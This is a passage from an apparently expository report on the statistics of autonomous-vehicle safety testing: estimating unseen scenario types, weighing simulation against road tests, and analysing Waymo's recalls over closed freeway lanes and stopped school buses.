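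More seriously, the trained network assigns every scene to the nearest existing category. If a horse walked onto the highway, the method would assign the scene to the category with the most similar vehicle movements. Dividing the scenes into more categories made each category more uniform, but Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose how many to use.

### One missing type or many

The coupon model considers a single missing type. Hauer and colleagues write that, for the list of 45 types with 50,000 samples, there is a 99% probability that no new type with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or higher exists. The calculation shows only that one such type, if it existed, would have had a 99% chance of appearing. Several types might be missing. If there are 100 undiscovered types, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, then each has a 95% chance of appearing within 30,000 scenes, but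 the chance that all 100 appear is only 0.6%, and on average five are still missing.

*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) derives an upper limit on probability that covers all unseen types at once, however many there are. For 200,000 scenes, a type that the engineers named in advance and never saw has a probability below 1 in 67,000, at 95% confidence. For all unseen types at once, the limit is about 1 in 16,000. In the invented log, probably no unseen type is more common than that, yet together the unseen types make up about one scene in 333, so there must be dozens of them at least.

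### Types seen too seldom

A car may have met a type of scene once or twice and still handle it badly. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the estimate to this case. They choose a minimum number of examples, $m$, and ask how much of real use consists of types that appear fewer than $m$ times in the data:

$$B(m) = \sum_x p_x\,\mathbf{1}[N_x < m]$$

Here $N_x$ is the number of times type $x$ appears, and the last factor is 1 if that number is below $m$ and 0 otherwise. When $m=1$, the measure is the probability of a new type. Pal and colleagues also propose multiplying each term by a risk weight, which brings the measure closer to the sum of probability times harm that defines the risk from unknown unsafe scenarios.

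The tests used motion data from wearable sensors and 275 hospital admissions, not vehicle data. With a minimum of five examples, the blind-spot mass was 94.9% in both datasets. The abstract describes this as a Good–Turing estimate, but the methods section states that all results use observed frequencies, $N_x/n$, in place of the true probabilities. This assigns zero probability to any type that never appeared, so $B(1)=0$ for any data. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* proves more generally that a maximum-likelihood model restricted to the observed classes always estimates the unseen share as zero.

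The mistake is easy to correct. In the general form of Good–Turing that Lee and Böhme set out, types seen exactly $k$ times have a combined probability of about $(k+1)\Phi_{k+1}/n$. Adding this up for every $k$ below $m$ gives

$$\hat{B}(m) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} j\,\Phi_j ,$$

which is the share of observations whose type appears $m$ times *or fewer*. Pal and colleagues in effect computed the share whose type appears *fewer than* $m$ times. In the fleet log, with $m=2$, their method gives 0.3% and Good–Turing gives 0.5%.

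The correction could only raise the 94.9%, but that figure mainly reflects how finely the team divided the data. In the hospital records, it means that about 261 of the 275 admissions had a main diagnosis code that appeared fewer than five times, which is unsurprising given how many codes there are. In one set of sensor data, the team increased the number of states from 14 to 44 and then 78 by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, and the blind-spot mass rose each time. The 94.9% for wearables required a still finer division. A different choice of states would have produced a different number in either field, although Pal and colleagues treat the match between the two as a replication.

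### Fixing surprises one at a time

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) argues that when surprises follow a heavy-tailed distribution, fixing the ones found in testing may do little to improve a car. It compares two hypothetical cars that each meet one surprise per million miles. The second car has 100,000 kinds of surprise, so fixing everything found in a billion test miles barely improves it.

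Good–Turing estimates can distinguish the two cars. The table shows the average results of driving the billion miles, assuming the engineers don't fix any of the surprises until the driving is finished.

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises met | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Different kinds met | 100 | 995 |
| Kinds met exactly once | 0 | 990 |
| Estimated share of later surprises that will be new | 0% | 99% |

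Dividing the 990 kinds by a billion miles gives a rate of one new surprise per 1.01 million miles. This is the same rate Koopman calculated for the second car after all the fixes. Engineers with a real failure log could do the same division without knowing how many kinds of surprise exist.

Developers would need to recognise when a kind of surprise repeats. If they fix each kind as soon as it occurs, it can't happen again, and every kind will seem to occur only once. To count repeats, they would have to keep running the original software on the new recordings.

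A slowing rate of discovery is a poor substitute for this calculation. *The Statistical Compass* shows that if there are $K$ equally likely types, the average number still unseen after $n$ scenes is $K(1-1/K)^n$. With 100,000 types, the first 1,000 scenes reveal about 995 new types, and the last 1,000 of 200,000 scenes reveal only about 136. About 13,500 types are still missing at that point, although the catalogue looks nearly complete.

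Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) add in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* that a system that passes a set of tests is free only of the defects those tests can find. The argument assumes, however, that each fix removes one kind of surprise. Retraining a car to slow down for any unidentified object in its path might, if it worked, remove thousands of kinds at once, and progress would be much faster than in the second hypothetical car.

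Koopman doubts that this will be enough. Retraining may not fix even the edge case it was meant for, and Koopman asks whether developers can catch enough edge cases to make the remaining risk tolerable, a point he puts "easily a decade away". *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* therefore calls for vehicles that can detect a surprise and stay safe when they meet one. That depends on calibration, but Koopman considers machine learning prone to overconfidence in these situations.

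### Scenes that arrive together

Good–Turing and the coupon model assume that scenes are independent draws, but consecutive scenes from one drive are not independent. Koopman, Kane and Black list events that affect many cars at once, such as a blizzard, a wildfire or Halloween costumes. A fleet might record 300 pedestrians in inflatable dinosaur suits in one evening. Such costumes would then count as common, although the fleet had seen them on only one occasion.

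Engineers can reduce this problem by counting drives instead of scenes. Suppose the 200,000 scenes come from 4,000 drives of 50 scenes each, and 2,400 types appear on only one drive, some of them in many of its scenes. By the same shuffling argument, the next drive should contain 2,400/4,000, or 0.6, new types on average. Each new type takes up at least one of the drive's 50 scenes, so at least 0.6/50, or 1.2%, of scenes should be of a new type, which is four times the original estimate. Drives on the same snowy day are still related, so counting by day or by storm might raise the estimate again.

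### A world that changes

The log must also be recorded under the same conditions as the driving it is used to predict. Hauer and colleagues give the example of a team that collects data only in flat country, where more driving is unlikely to reveal mountain scenarios. The scenarios in a log depend on the driver too. Koopman, Kane and Black suggest that people may habitually slow down before tight curves, so their logs contain few cases of a fast-moving car meeting an obstacle there. An ADS that takes the curves faster would create scenarios that are rare or absent in the log.

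*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists software updates and changing environments among the reasons why the assumptions of constant failure rates and independence may not hold. Koopman wrote similarly on the System Safety mailing list in December 2025 that every update "potentially invalidates previous experience". This problem is less severe for scenario types than for failures, because a new software version doesn't change how often bicycles appear, so much of the log remains useful. But an update can change which types are unsafe, so engineers would have to retest the types seen once.

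### A list of types that engineers agree on

The estimate can take almost any value, depending on how finely the list divides scenarios into types. It is 100% if the exact speed and position of every vehicle define a type, because no two scenes match, and 0% if "driving" is the only type. A useful list groups scenes that are equally safe or unsafe for the car, but engineers can't know which scenes those are until they understand how the car fails.

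There is no standard list of driving scenarios. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work that found even the terms "scene", "situation" and "scenario" inconsistently defined. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) reviews many competing measures of coverage and quotes one definition that allows developers to measure coverage against a predefined set of scenarios. A test programme could reach 100% on that measure and still omit every scenario its developers had not thought of. Roßberg and colleagues raise the same objection to methods that describe scenes with predefined tags.

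Combinations are particularly easy to miss. Koopman describes a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign and a construction worker holding a portable one. The car should stop and then go for the pedestrian's sign, but wait for the worker to turn the portable sign around. If a list recorded only "pedestrian" and "stop sign", both scenes would fall under one type, and the second would never count as new.

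The same error can occur if the car's own perception system sorts the scenes into types. In the Tsinghua group's example, a street cleaner sitting on the ground looked much like a traffic cone. If the detector confidently labels the cleaner as a cone, the log records another ordinary scene with a cone instead of a type seen once. If this happened to a third of the 600 types seen once, the estimate would fall from 0.3% to 0.2%, even though the car would meet new types as often as before.

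## Estimating road risk from simulated scenarios

Once engineers have a list of scenario types, they can test the car in each one, usually in simulation. To estimate a failure rate for real roads from the results, they also need to know how often each scenario occurs there and whether the car fails about as often in the simulator as in traffic. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) shows how to include both in the estimate. In its worked example, adding 50,000 simulated runs barely changes the upper limit on the car's near-miss rate obtained from 500 road tests.

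### Failure probability per scenario

Zhao and colleagues measure risk by the probability that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from real use. A failure can be a crash, a near miss or a human takeover, provided that engineers settle on one meaning before they start counting. If they divide the operational design domain into $n$ groups of scenarios, the overall probability is

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,\theta_i ,$$

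where $p_i$ is the share of group $i$ in the operational profile and $\theta_i$ is the probability of failure within that group. The table applies this to an invented car with three groups.

| Group | Share of scenarios | Probability of failure | Failures per million scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following traffic | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 9 |
| Another car cuts in | 9% | 1 in 10,000 | 9 |
| Pedestrian crosses at night | 1% | 1 in 500 | 20 |

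The car fails 38 times per million scenarios, and more than half of those failures come from the rarest group. If the same car moves to a district where pedestrians crossing at night make up 3% of scenarios and following traffic 88%, its failure rate roughly doubles to 78 per million, although it behaves the same in every group. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) therefore treats two operating contexts as different probability distributions over the same scenarios, each with its own probability of failure.

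### Why full coverage is not a risk estimate

Engineers have fully covered a catalogue of scenarios when they have run at least one test in every group. Coverage doesn't give them the values they need for the formula, which are the failure probability in each group and the group's share of real driving.

Suppose the engineers run 1,000 tests in each of the three groups. On average they see about two failures in 3,000 tests, or 0.07%, which is 18 times the car's actual failure rate, because the pedestrian scenario makes up a third of the tests but only 1% of the driving. Weighting each group by its share of driving removes this error but leaves a large uncertainty. If the car passes all 1,000 tests in ordinary following traffic, the engineers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate there is below 0.3%. Since this group makes up 90% of driving, it alone could contribute about 2,700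 failures per million scenarios.

Test generators also tend to pick difficult cases within each group, so the share of failed tests overstates the group's failure probability unless engineers correct for the selection.

The number of faults found is also a poor measure of progress. Zhao and colleagues point out that a test programme might find only faults as rare as the 5,000-year faults in Adams's IBM records, and fixing those would hardly make the car safer.

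### Chosen scenarios and random driving

Zhao and colleagues compare the two ways of testing by adapting a model of ordinary software testing by Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini (1998). In the model's simplest form, the car has one fault, which makes it fail in a share $q$ of real scenarios. If a test exposes the fault, the engineers remove it completely without introducing another. If no test exposes it, the failure probability remains $q$.

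After $t$ scenarios drawn at random from real use, the fault has survived with probability $(1-q)^t$, so the expected failure probability is

$$q\,(1-q)^t .$$

With chosen scenarios, engineers run $t_i$ tests in group $i$, and each has a probability $d_i$ of exposing the fault. The expected failure probability is then

$$q \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-d_i)^{t_i} .$$

Suppose engineers can run 10,000 tests. They can test random scenarios or divide the tests equally among the 100 groups in their catalogue, which gives 100 tests per group. The table shows three invented cases, with expected failures per million real scenarios. When the dangerous scenario occurs, the car fails 10% of the time in the first and last rows and 0.1% of the time in the middle row.

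| Where the fault lies | Share of driving | Before testing | After random tests | After chosen tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare group in the catalogue | 0.01% | 10 | 9.0 | Below 0.001 |
| A common group in the catalogue | 50% | 500 | 3.4 | 452 |
| A rare group missing from the catalogue | 0.01% | 10 | 9.0 | 10 |

In the top row, 10,000 random scenarios contain the rare situation about once, so random testing usually misses the fault. The catalogue tests that situation 100 times and almost certainly exposes the fault. In the middle row, random testing runs about 5,000 tests in the common group, where the fault shows up in one scenario in 1,000. The catalogue runs only 100 tests in that group and the other 9,900 in groups where the fault can't occur.

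When each group gets the same number of tests, the chosen tests do better than random ones if the dangerous group makes up a smaller share of real driving than of the test programme (1% here). This assumes that a test within the group is equally likely to expose the fault under either method. If the fault can appear in any group, as a perception error might, chosen tests do better when each is more likely to trigger it than a random scenario. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better.

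They don't consider the case in the bottom row, because their groups together cover the whole operational design domain. The formula still applies. Every $d_i$ is zero, so the product is 1 and the risk stays at $q$ however many tests the engineers run. Random driving on real roads would have a 95% chance of encountering the fault within about 300,000 scenarios. Random scenarios in a simulator would help only if the simulator could produce the missing situation.

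### The case for simulation

Simulation can test dangerous situations cheaply and safely. A test team cannot have a person step in front of a moving car a thousand times, and waiting for it to happen on the road takes too long and may end in an injury. A simulator can also rerun every scenario after a software update, whereas a failure-free test drive would have to start again from zero.

Importance sampling lets engineers simulate dangerous events far more often than they occur on the road and still estimate the real crash rate. Suppose an aggressive cut-in occurs in one of every 10,000 real scenarios, and the car crashes in 10% of these cut-ins. The true rate of cut-in crashes is then one per 100,000 scenarios. In the simulator, engineers put the cut-in into half of all runs, 5,000 times its natural frequency, and count each resulting crash as 1/5,000 of a crash. In 1,000 runs they would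 expect 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes, which count as 0.01 crashes, or one per 100,000 runs. At the natural frequency, they would need a million runs to expect ten crashes.

The correction is accurate only if engineers use the right natural frequency. If they assume that the cut-in occurs once in 10,000 scenarios but it really occurs once in 2,000, the estimate is five times too low. The simulated car must also behave like the real one.

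### Risk Estimation Fidelity

Zhao and colleagues propose a test of that last condition, which they call Risk Estimation Fidelity. Engineers estimate the failure probability from road tests, $\hat\theta^r$, and from simulation, $\hat\theta^s$. They choose a tolerance $\epsilon$ and a small probability $\alpha$, and the simulator passes if

$$P\bigl(|\hat\theta^s - \hat\theta^r| \le \epsilon\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

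The simulated and road estimates can differ because of chance in either sample or because the simulator does not accurately represent the road. More tests reduce the differences due to chance, but those due to the simulator remain until it is improved.

In the example, a failure is a near miss, the tolerance is 2 percentage points and the required probability is 95%.

1. The engineers run 500 road scenarios drawn from the operational profile and record 17 near misses, or 3.4%.
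2. They run 2,000 comparable scenarios in the simulator and record 45 near misses, or 2.25%.
3. The difference is 1.15 points, with a standard error of 0.88. Treating it as normally distributed gives an 83% probability that it lies within 2 points, so the simulator fails.
4. They double the simulated runs to 4,000 and now have 102 near misses, or 2.55%. The probability rises to 91%, which is still a fail.
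5. They improve the simulator and record 58 near misses in 2,000 new runs, or 2.9%. The simulator passes, with a probability of 95.1%.
6. They run 50,000 more scenarios in the improved simulator and record 1,415 near misses, or 2.83%. The 95% interval for the simulated rate is 2.69% to 2.98%.

The extra runs in step 4 helped mainly because the simulated rate happened to rise. About 86% of the variance in step 3 comes from the 500 road tests, and simulation can't reduce that part. If the simulated rate had stayed at 2.25%, even unlimited runs would have raised the probability only from 83% to 85%.

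### What the 50,000 runs added

Zhao and colleagues widen the simulated interval by the tolerance of 2 points at each end to get an interval for the road. Each of the two steps has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence level is 90%. The table compares the result with intervals calculated from the 500 road tests alone.

| Evidence | Confidence level | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
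| Road tests alone | 95% | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| Road tests alone | 90% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| Road tests, simulator check and 50,000 runs | 90% | 0.7% | 5.0% |

The upper limit matters for safety because it shows how bad the car might be. With the simulation, it is 4.98% at 90% confidence, while the road tests alone give 4.99% at 95% confidence. At 90% confidence, the road tests alone give better limits at both ends than the simulation does. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the new interval may be tighter on only one side, but say engineers can improve it by certifying a smaller tolerance or adding synthetic data.

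More simulation runs would help little here because the simulated interval is already only 0.3 points wide. The tolerance can't shrink far either, because it depends on the same 500 road tests. To pass the check at 95%, it must be at least the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors. If the simulated rate is below the road rate, adding that tolerance to it gives at least the road rate plus 1.645 standard errors, which is the upper end of the road tests' own 90% interval. If the simulated rate is above the road rate, the limit is higher still. Unless the simulated rate drops in a longer run, this procedure can't bring the upper limit below the one the road tests give by themselves.

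In another version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues leave out the final interval and warn about very rare failures. If the car fails in one road scenario in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that 500 road tests contain no failure. A simulator in which the car never fails would then agree perfectly with the road sample and pass at any tolerance. The warning matters because serious failures are at least this rare. In the same version, they recommend repeating the check as road data accumulate after release.

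The check would also pass if the rates were equal but the failures differed, for example if all the near misses on the road came from low sun and all the simulated ones from cut-ins. A bare count of near misses is the kind of coarse record Salako and Muhammad warn about. Zhao and colleagues suggest treating the two errors differently in future, because a simulated failure that never happens on the road may be tolerable, but a real hazard missing from the simulator is not. They also plan a Bayesian version, which could be used in methods such as conservative Bayesian inference.

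### Replaying the same scenes

A different use of simulation can tighten the road estimate. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, pair the two kinds of test by replaying each road scene in the simulator. If the simulator tends to give a bad result in the same scenes as the road, engineers can use it to correct for an unusually easy or hard road sample. With $n$ paired scenes, $k$ further scenes that they run only in simulation, and a correlation $\rho$ between the paired results, the variance of the road estimate falls to

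$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)\mathrm{Var}(F) ,$$

where $F$ is the road result for one scene. The simulator's average doesn't have to match the road's, because the paired scenes reveal the difference.

With Zhao and colleagues' numbers, 500 paired scenes and 50,000 simulated ones would shrink the margin of error at 95% confidence from 1.6 points to 0.7 if the correlation were 0.9, and to 1.4 if it were 0.5. In tests with driving data and a four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues consistently got less uncertain estimates with this method than by simply averaging the results.

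A correlation of 0.9 is hard to reach for near misses, because the simulator would have to reproduce about nine in ten of the individual near misses and add very few that did not happen on the road. The method estimates averages, and Luo and colleagues say that measuring rare extremes and known failure modes is a separate task. It works best for a quantity that can be measured in every scene, such as the smallest time gap to another vehicle. The extra simulated scenes must come from the same operational profile as the road tests, so the engineers still need a representative log.

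### Crash rates from 63 hours of driving

An earlier study, *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023), put uncertainty limits on a simulated risk. It multiplied how often a type of scenario occurs per hour by the probability of a crash when it does. According to the abstract, this method could support claims such as 95% certainty that the fatality rate is below one per 10 million hours. The case study estimated crashes, not deaths, for a simple adaptive cruise control with no driver intervening.

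The data came from 20 drivers who each drove a 50 km route six times, 63 hours in all. De Gelder and Op den Camp fitted a distribution to the speeds, gaps and decelerations in each type of scenario, then drew new scenarios from it and simulated them. They used importance sampling to concentrate on critical scenarios.

| Scenario | Times per hour | Crash probability | Crashes per hour | Standard deviation |
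|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 20.6 | 0.73% | 0.151 | 0.033 |
| Another car cuts in | 4.7 | 0.19% | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Approaching a slower car | 4.6 | 0.92% | 0.043 | 0.024 |

Together these come to about one crash every five hours, far too many for any real product, but the authors had chosen a simple controller for the demonstration. They estimated how much of the uncertainty in the crash probability came from the limited driving data, by repeatedly resampling the recorded scenarios, and how much came from the limited number of simulations. In all three types, the simulations accounted for less than 1% of the variance. As in Zhao and colleagues' example, running more simulations would have reduced the uncertainty very little, because nearly all of it came from the shortage of road data.

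A single scene could change the estimated risk. After about 37 hours of recording, the car approached a vehicle travelling at 41 km/h while driving at about 100 km/h itself. Adding this scene changed the fitted distribution in the region where most of the crashes occur and produced a small peak in the estimated risk. Its influence shrank as more data was added. A team that had stopped recording a few hours earlier would not have known that its data lacked such a scene.

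The limits assume an accurate simulator and cover only variation within the listed types. De Gelder and Op den Camp leave open whether the list is complete, a problem they compare to estimating the number of unseen species.

### A certificate for individual driving skills

The most recent proposal, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tests known scenarios and estimates a crash rate separately. Its two tests are meant for an independent body that has no access to the car's software. The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a human driving test and certifies one skill at a time. The Driving Intelligence Test puts the car into simulated traffic and estimates how often it crashes.

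A certificate for cut-ins, for instance, means that the car avoided a collision in every sampled case of one predefined scenario. The cases vary only in the gap to the other car and the difference in speed, and the other car holds its speed and doesn't react. The test excludes trivial cases and unavoidable collisions, and samples riskier cases more densely. To extend the result to untested cases, Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. In their example, they set the probability that there are no failures near a passed case to 1, so the certificate's stated confidence depends on an assumption that the test doesn't check.

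*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS, which passed the tests for 6 of 14 driving skills. The car never hit a pedestrian on a crosswalk, but when the pedestrian crossed elsewhere, as in the Tempe crash, 79% of the runs ended in a collision. It also failed the unprotected left turn, although only 2.6% of those runs ended in a collision, because a single collision is enough to fail.

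Passing is weaker evidence than failing. The car earned its cut-in certificate with 36 cases, each run three times. A car with a 1% chance of crashing in each run would have a 34% chance of completing all 108 without a crash. The 14 skills also cover crash types that account for only 63.3% of the crashes reported in the surrounding county, so a car with all 14 certificates could have any failure rate in the other types. No certificate gives a crash rate, because the sampled cases don't follow the operational profile.

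The Driving Intelligence Test estimates a crash rate from about 3,500 simulated laps of a test site with junctions and roundabouts, using importance sampling to make conflicts more frequent. Autoware crashed about 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 per million miles. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, very close to the real figure. This agreement is limited evidence that the simulation is accurate, because the method adjusts the simulated drivers' errors to match real crash statistics. It also doesn't test the estimate for Autoware. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing a system's own crash rates in simulation and on the road, but there is no road figure for Autoware.

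The difference is 1,000 times, so even an imprecise simulator can support the conclusion that Autoware is much less safe than a human driver in this traffic. Confirming that a car is 20% safer than human drivers would require a far more precise simulator.

The simulated traffic also exposed a fault that nobody had been looking for. When another car edged into a small roundabout at one position relative to Autoware, the software replanned its path and got stuck. Most merging cars didn't trigger the fault, so a test based on a catalogue entry for "vehicle merges into roundabout" could easily have missed it. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

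In all these Autoware tests, the team bypassed the perception system and gave the software the true positions of the surrounding road users. The tests could therefore reveal poor decisions about a pedestrian whose position the software had been given, but not whether its detector would have missed the pedestrian or confidently labelled them as something else.

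## Waymo's recalls over closed lanes and school buses

Twice within a year, Waymo found a hazard in its robotaxis, updated the software, reported the repair to the regulator and then had more incidents of the same kind. In autumn 2025, its cars drove past school buses that had stopped for children. In spring 2026, they drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. By late November 2026, California had barred the cars from its freeways, and NHTSA was reviewing whether the school-bus update had worked. Waymo's cars can still have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as the company reports, because a rare hazard barely changes the average.

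### Closed freeway lanes

A US manufacturer that decides its product has a safety defect must send NHTSA a notice called a Part 573 report. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) is therefore Waymo's own account of the first incidents. The later events in the table come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), and *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan).

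| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car drives past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved the cars' response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
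| 16–29 June | Waymo updates all 3,871 cars and starts to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed with cones |
| 18 November | Waymo suspends freeway driving nationwide, days after California's ban |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall |

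Waymo said that in the spring incidents the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. The first is a perception problem, and better calibrated confidence scores might help with it. The second is a planning problem that even perfect scores would not fix, because the car could recognise the cones and still drive between them to avoid a danger it ranked higher.

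The June update addressed both. It improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority over other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detects that it may be in such a zone, which is the kind of caution Uber's software lacked in Tempe. But the car won't slow down for this reason if its software is confident that the lane is open. Outside the car, Waymo improved its handling of planned closures and made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one.

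The June repair was Waymo's second. After the April incidents, Waymo had lifted its restrictions once it had improved the cars' awareness of freeway closures. Those incidents involved signs at ramps to planned construction zones, whereas in May the cars drove between cones on the freeway itself. The first repair may have worked for the ramps without covering the situation in May.

### The incidents of October and November

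The 11 incidents of autumn 2026 caused no reported collisions or injuries, according to Waymo's statement in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). This is only partly reassuring because, if the incidents were independent, 11 without a collision would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision probability of up to 24% per incident.

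The 24 incidents in the table probably weren't all independent, since 15 of them happened on three days. Cars with the same software and map can all make the same mistake at the same construction site, which is less likely with a dozen human drivers. For estimating a rate, seven cars making the same mistake at one site are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven, although the people working there are exposed to all seven cars.

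Three days after the update of 6 November, three cars entered closed lanes. There had been eight incidents in the 37 days before the update, or one every 4.6 days. By the rule for failure-free tests, Waymo would have needed about two weeks without an incident to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen at all, and about 20 weeks to show that it had fallen to a tenth of its earlier level.

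The next day, by Rivers's account, another Waymo tried to overtake police who were running a rolling roadblock, or traffic break, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. Hogan was confused by the first traffic break he met in California, but says he slowed down because it was obvious that he shouldn't try to pass a police car swerving with its lights on.

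California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesman called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department based the ban on three cars that had entered construction zones near Burlingame and on the one that tried to pass the patrol car.

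### How many cars the November recall covers

Some reports of the November recall give 3,871 vehicles and others 4,488. The higher figure is almost certainly right. Rivers takes it from the recall documents and says they cover both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) gives the same number. Waymo's June filing, which covered only fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway driving, listed exactly 3,871 vehicles, so the later reports probably took the lower figure from that filing.

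The change of scope also affects the safety evidence, because any confidence Waymo had gained in the June repair came from fifth-generation cars. That confidence would carry over to a new generation only if the new system recognised closed lanes at least as well. Zhao and colleagues' calculations for a new software version show how quickly doubt about such an assumption weakens the evidence from the old version.

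Waymo still had no lasting remedy for closed lanes at the end of November. Keeping the cars off freeways removes the hazard by shrinking the operational design domain, and it is the only measure in the sequence that doesn't depend on an estimate of how well the software recognises cones.

### An officer hidden from view

The second recall of 19 November concerns junctions where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. It came after a collision. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily hid the officer from it. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

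A person who has just seen an officer's raised hand will normally remain stopped when a van passes between them. If the Waymo's software discarded the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, the failure resembles the one in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. The public description doesn't establish that this happened, and the software may have failed in some other way.

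Waymo knew that police direct traffic, but it had apparently not tested, or not tested enough, the case of an officer who disappears halfway through an instruction. A catalogue with an entry for "police officer directs traffic" could count this scenario as covered.

### School buses: a fault that arrived with an update

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of it and down its left side while children were getting off on the right. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, which it describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

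Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The cars have long had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and by mid-September most cars had it. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

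Neither the feature nor the new prediction method was dangerous on its own, but together they were dangerous near a school bus. A software change had made this scenario unsafe, and for some weeks nobody noticed. During that time it was an unknown unsafe scenario, even though stopping for school buses is one of the most familiar requirements in American traffic law.

Waymo now dates the first known case to 22 September, the same day as the incident in Atlanta. Its engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in how often cars passed school buses with extended stop arms. On 30 October the company decided to correct the fault ahead of the next regular release, and it installed the correction in every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises keeping out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and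 no collisions linked to the fault.

A rise in September implies that Waymo's cars had already passed some stopped school buses for other reasons, so removing the new fault could at best return the rate to its earlier level. NHTSA had also considered earlier cases very likely, because Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. All those miles came before the August release, so they could not contain the fault that Waymo found and gave no evidence that the new version was safe.

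### After the correction

Waymo cars illegally passed school buses 19 times in Austin, Texas, in the 2025–26 school year, according to a letter from the school district described by the trade publication The Robot Report. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the passes happened after Waymo had assured the district that it had updated the software, but some of those cars may not have received the correction yet, since it took 12 days to reach all the cars.

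When Waymo announced the recall that December, it said it believed the update had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). Waymo was claiming a lower rate, but it didn't give the number that the district and the regulator needed.

The best documented later case happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account:

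1. A school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.
2. Three human drivers passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent its remote assistance staff a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another human driver passed the bus.
5. An agent in Michigan answered "No".
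6. The Waymo drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed.

By the reasoning in most calibration research, the software did well here because it stopped and sought help instead of acting on its own guess. The error came from remote assistance, which Koopman calls the "unlikely hero" of rare situations. The case is also relevant to the closed-lane recall, because Waymo's June repair included a larger role for remote assistance.

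Five human drivers passed the same bus illegally. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people do this before deciding on the recall, and Waymo's rate might well be lower. But a low rate would do little to reassure a parent watching an empty car drive past the stop arm. And one misunderstanding in an instruction to remote staff, or one software fault, can cause the same error in thousands of cars until somebody corrects it.

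### The regulator's query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency counted happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update.

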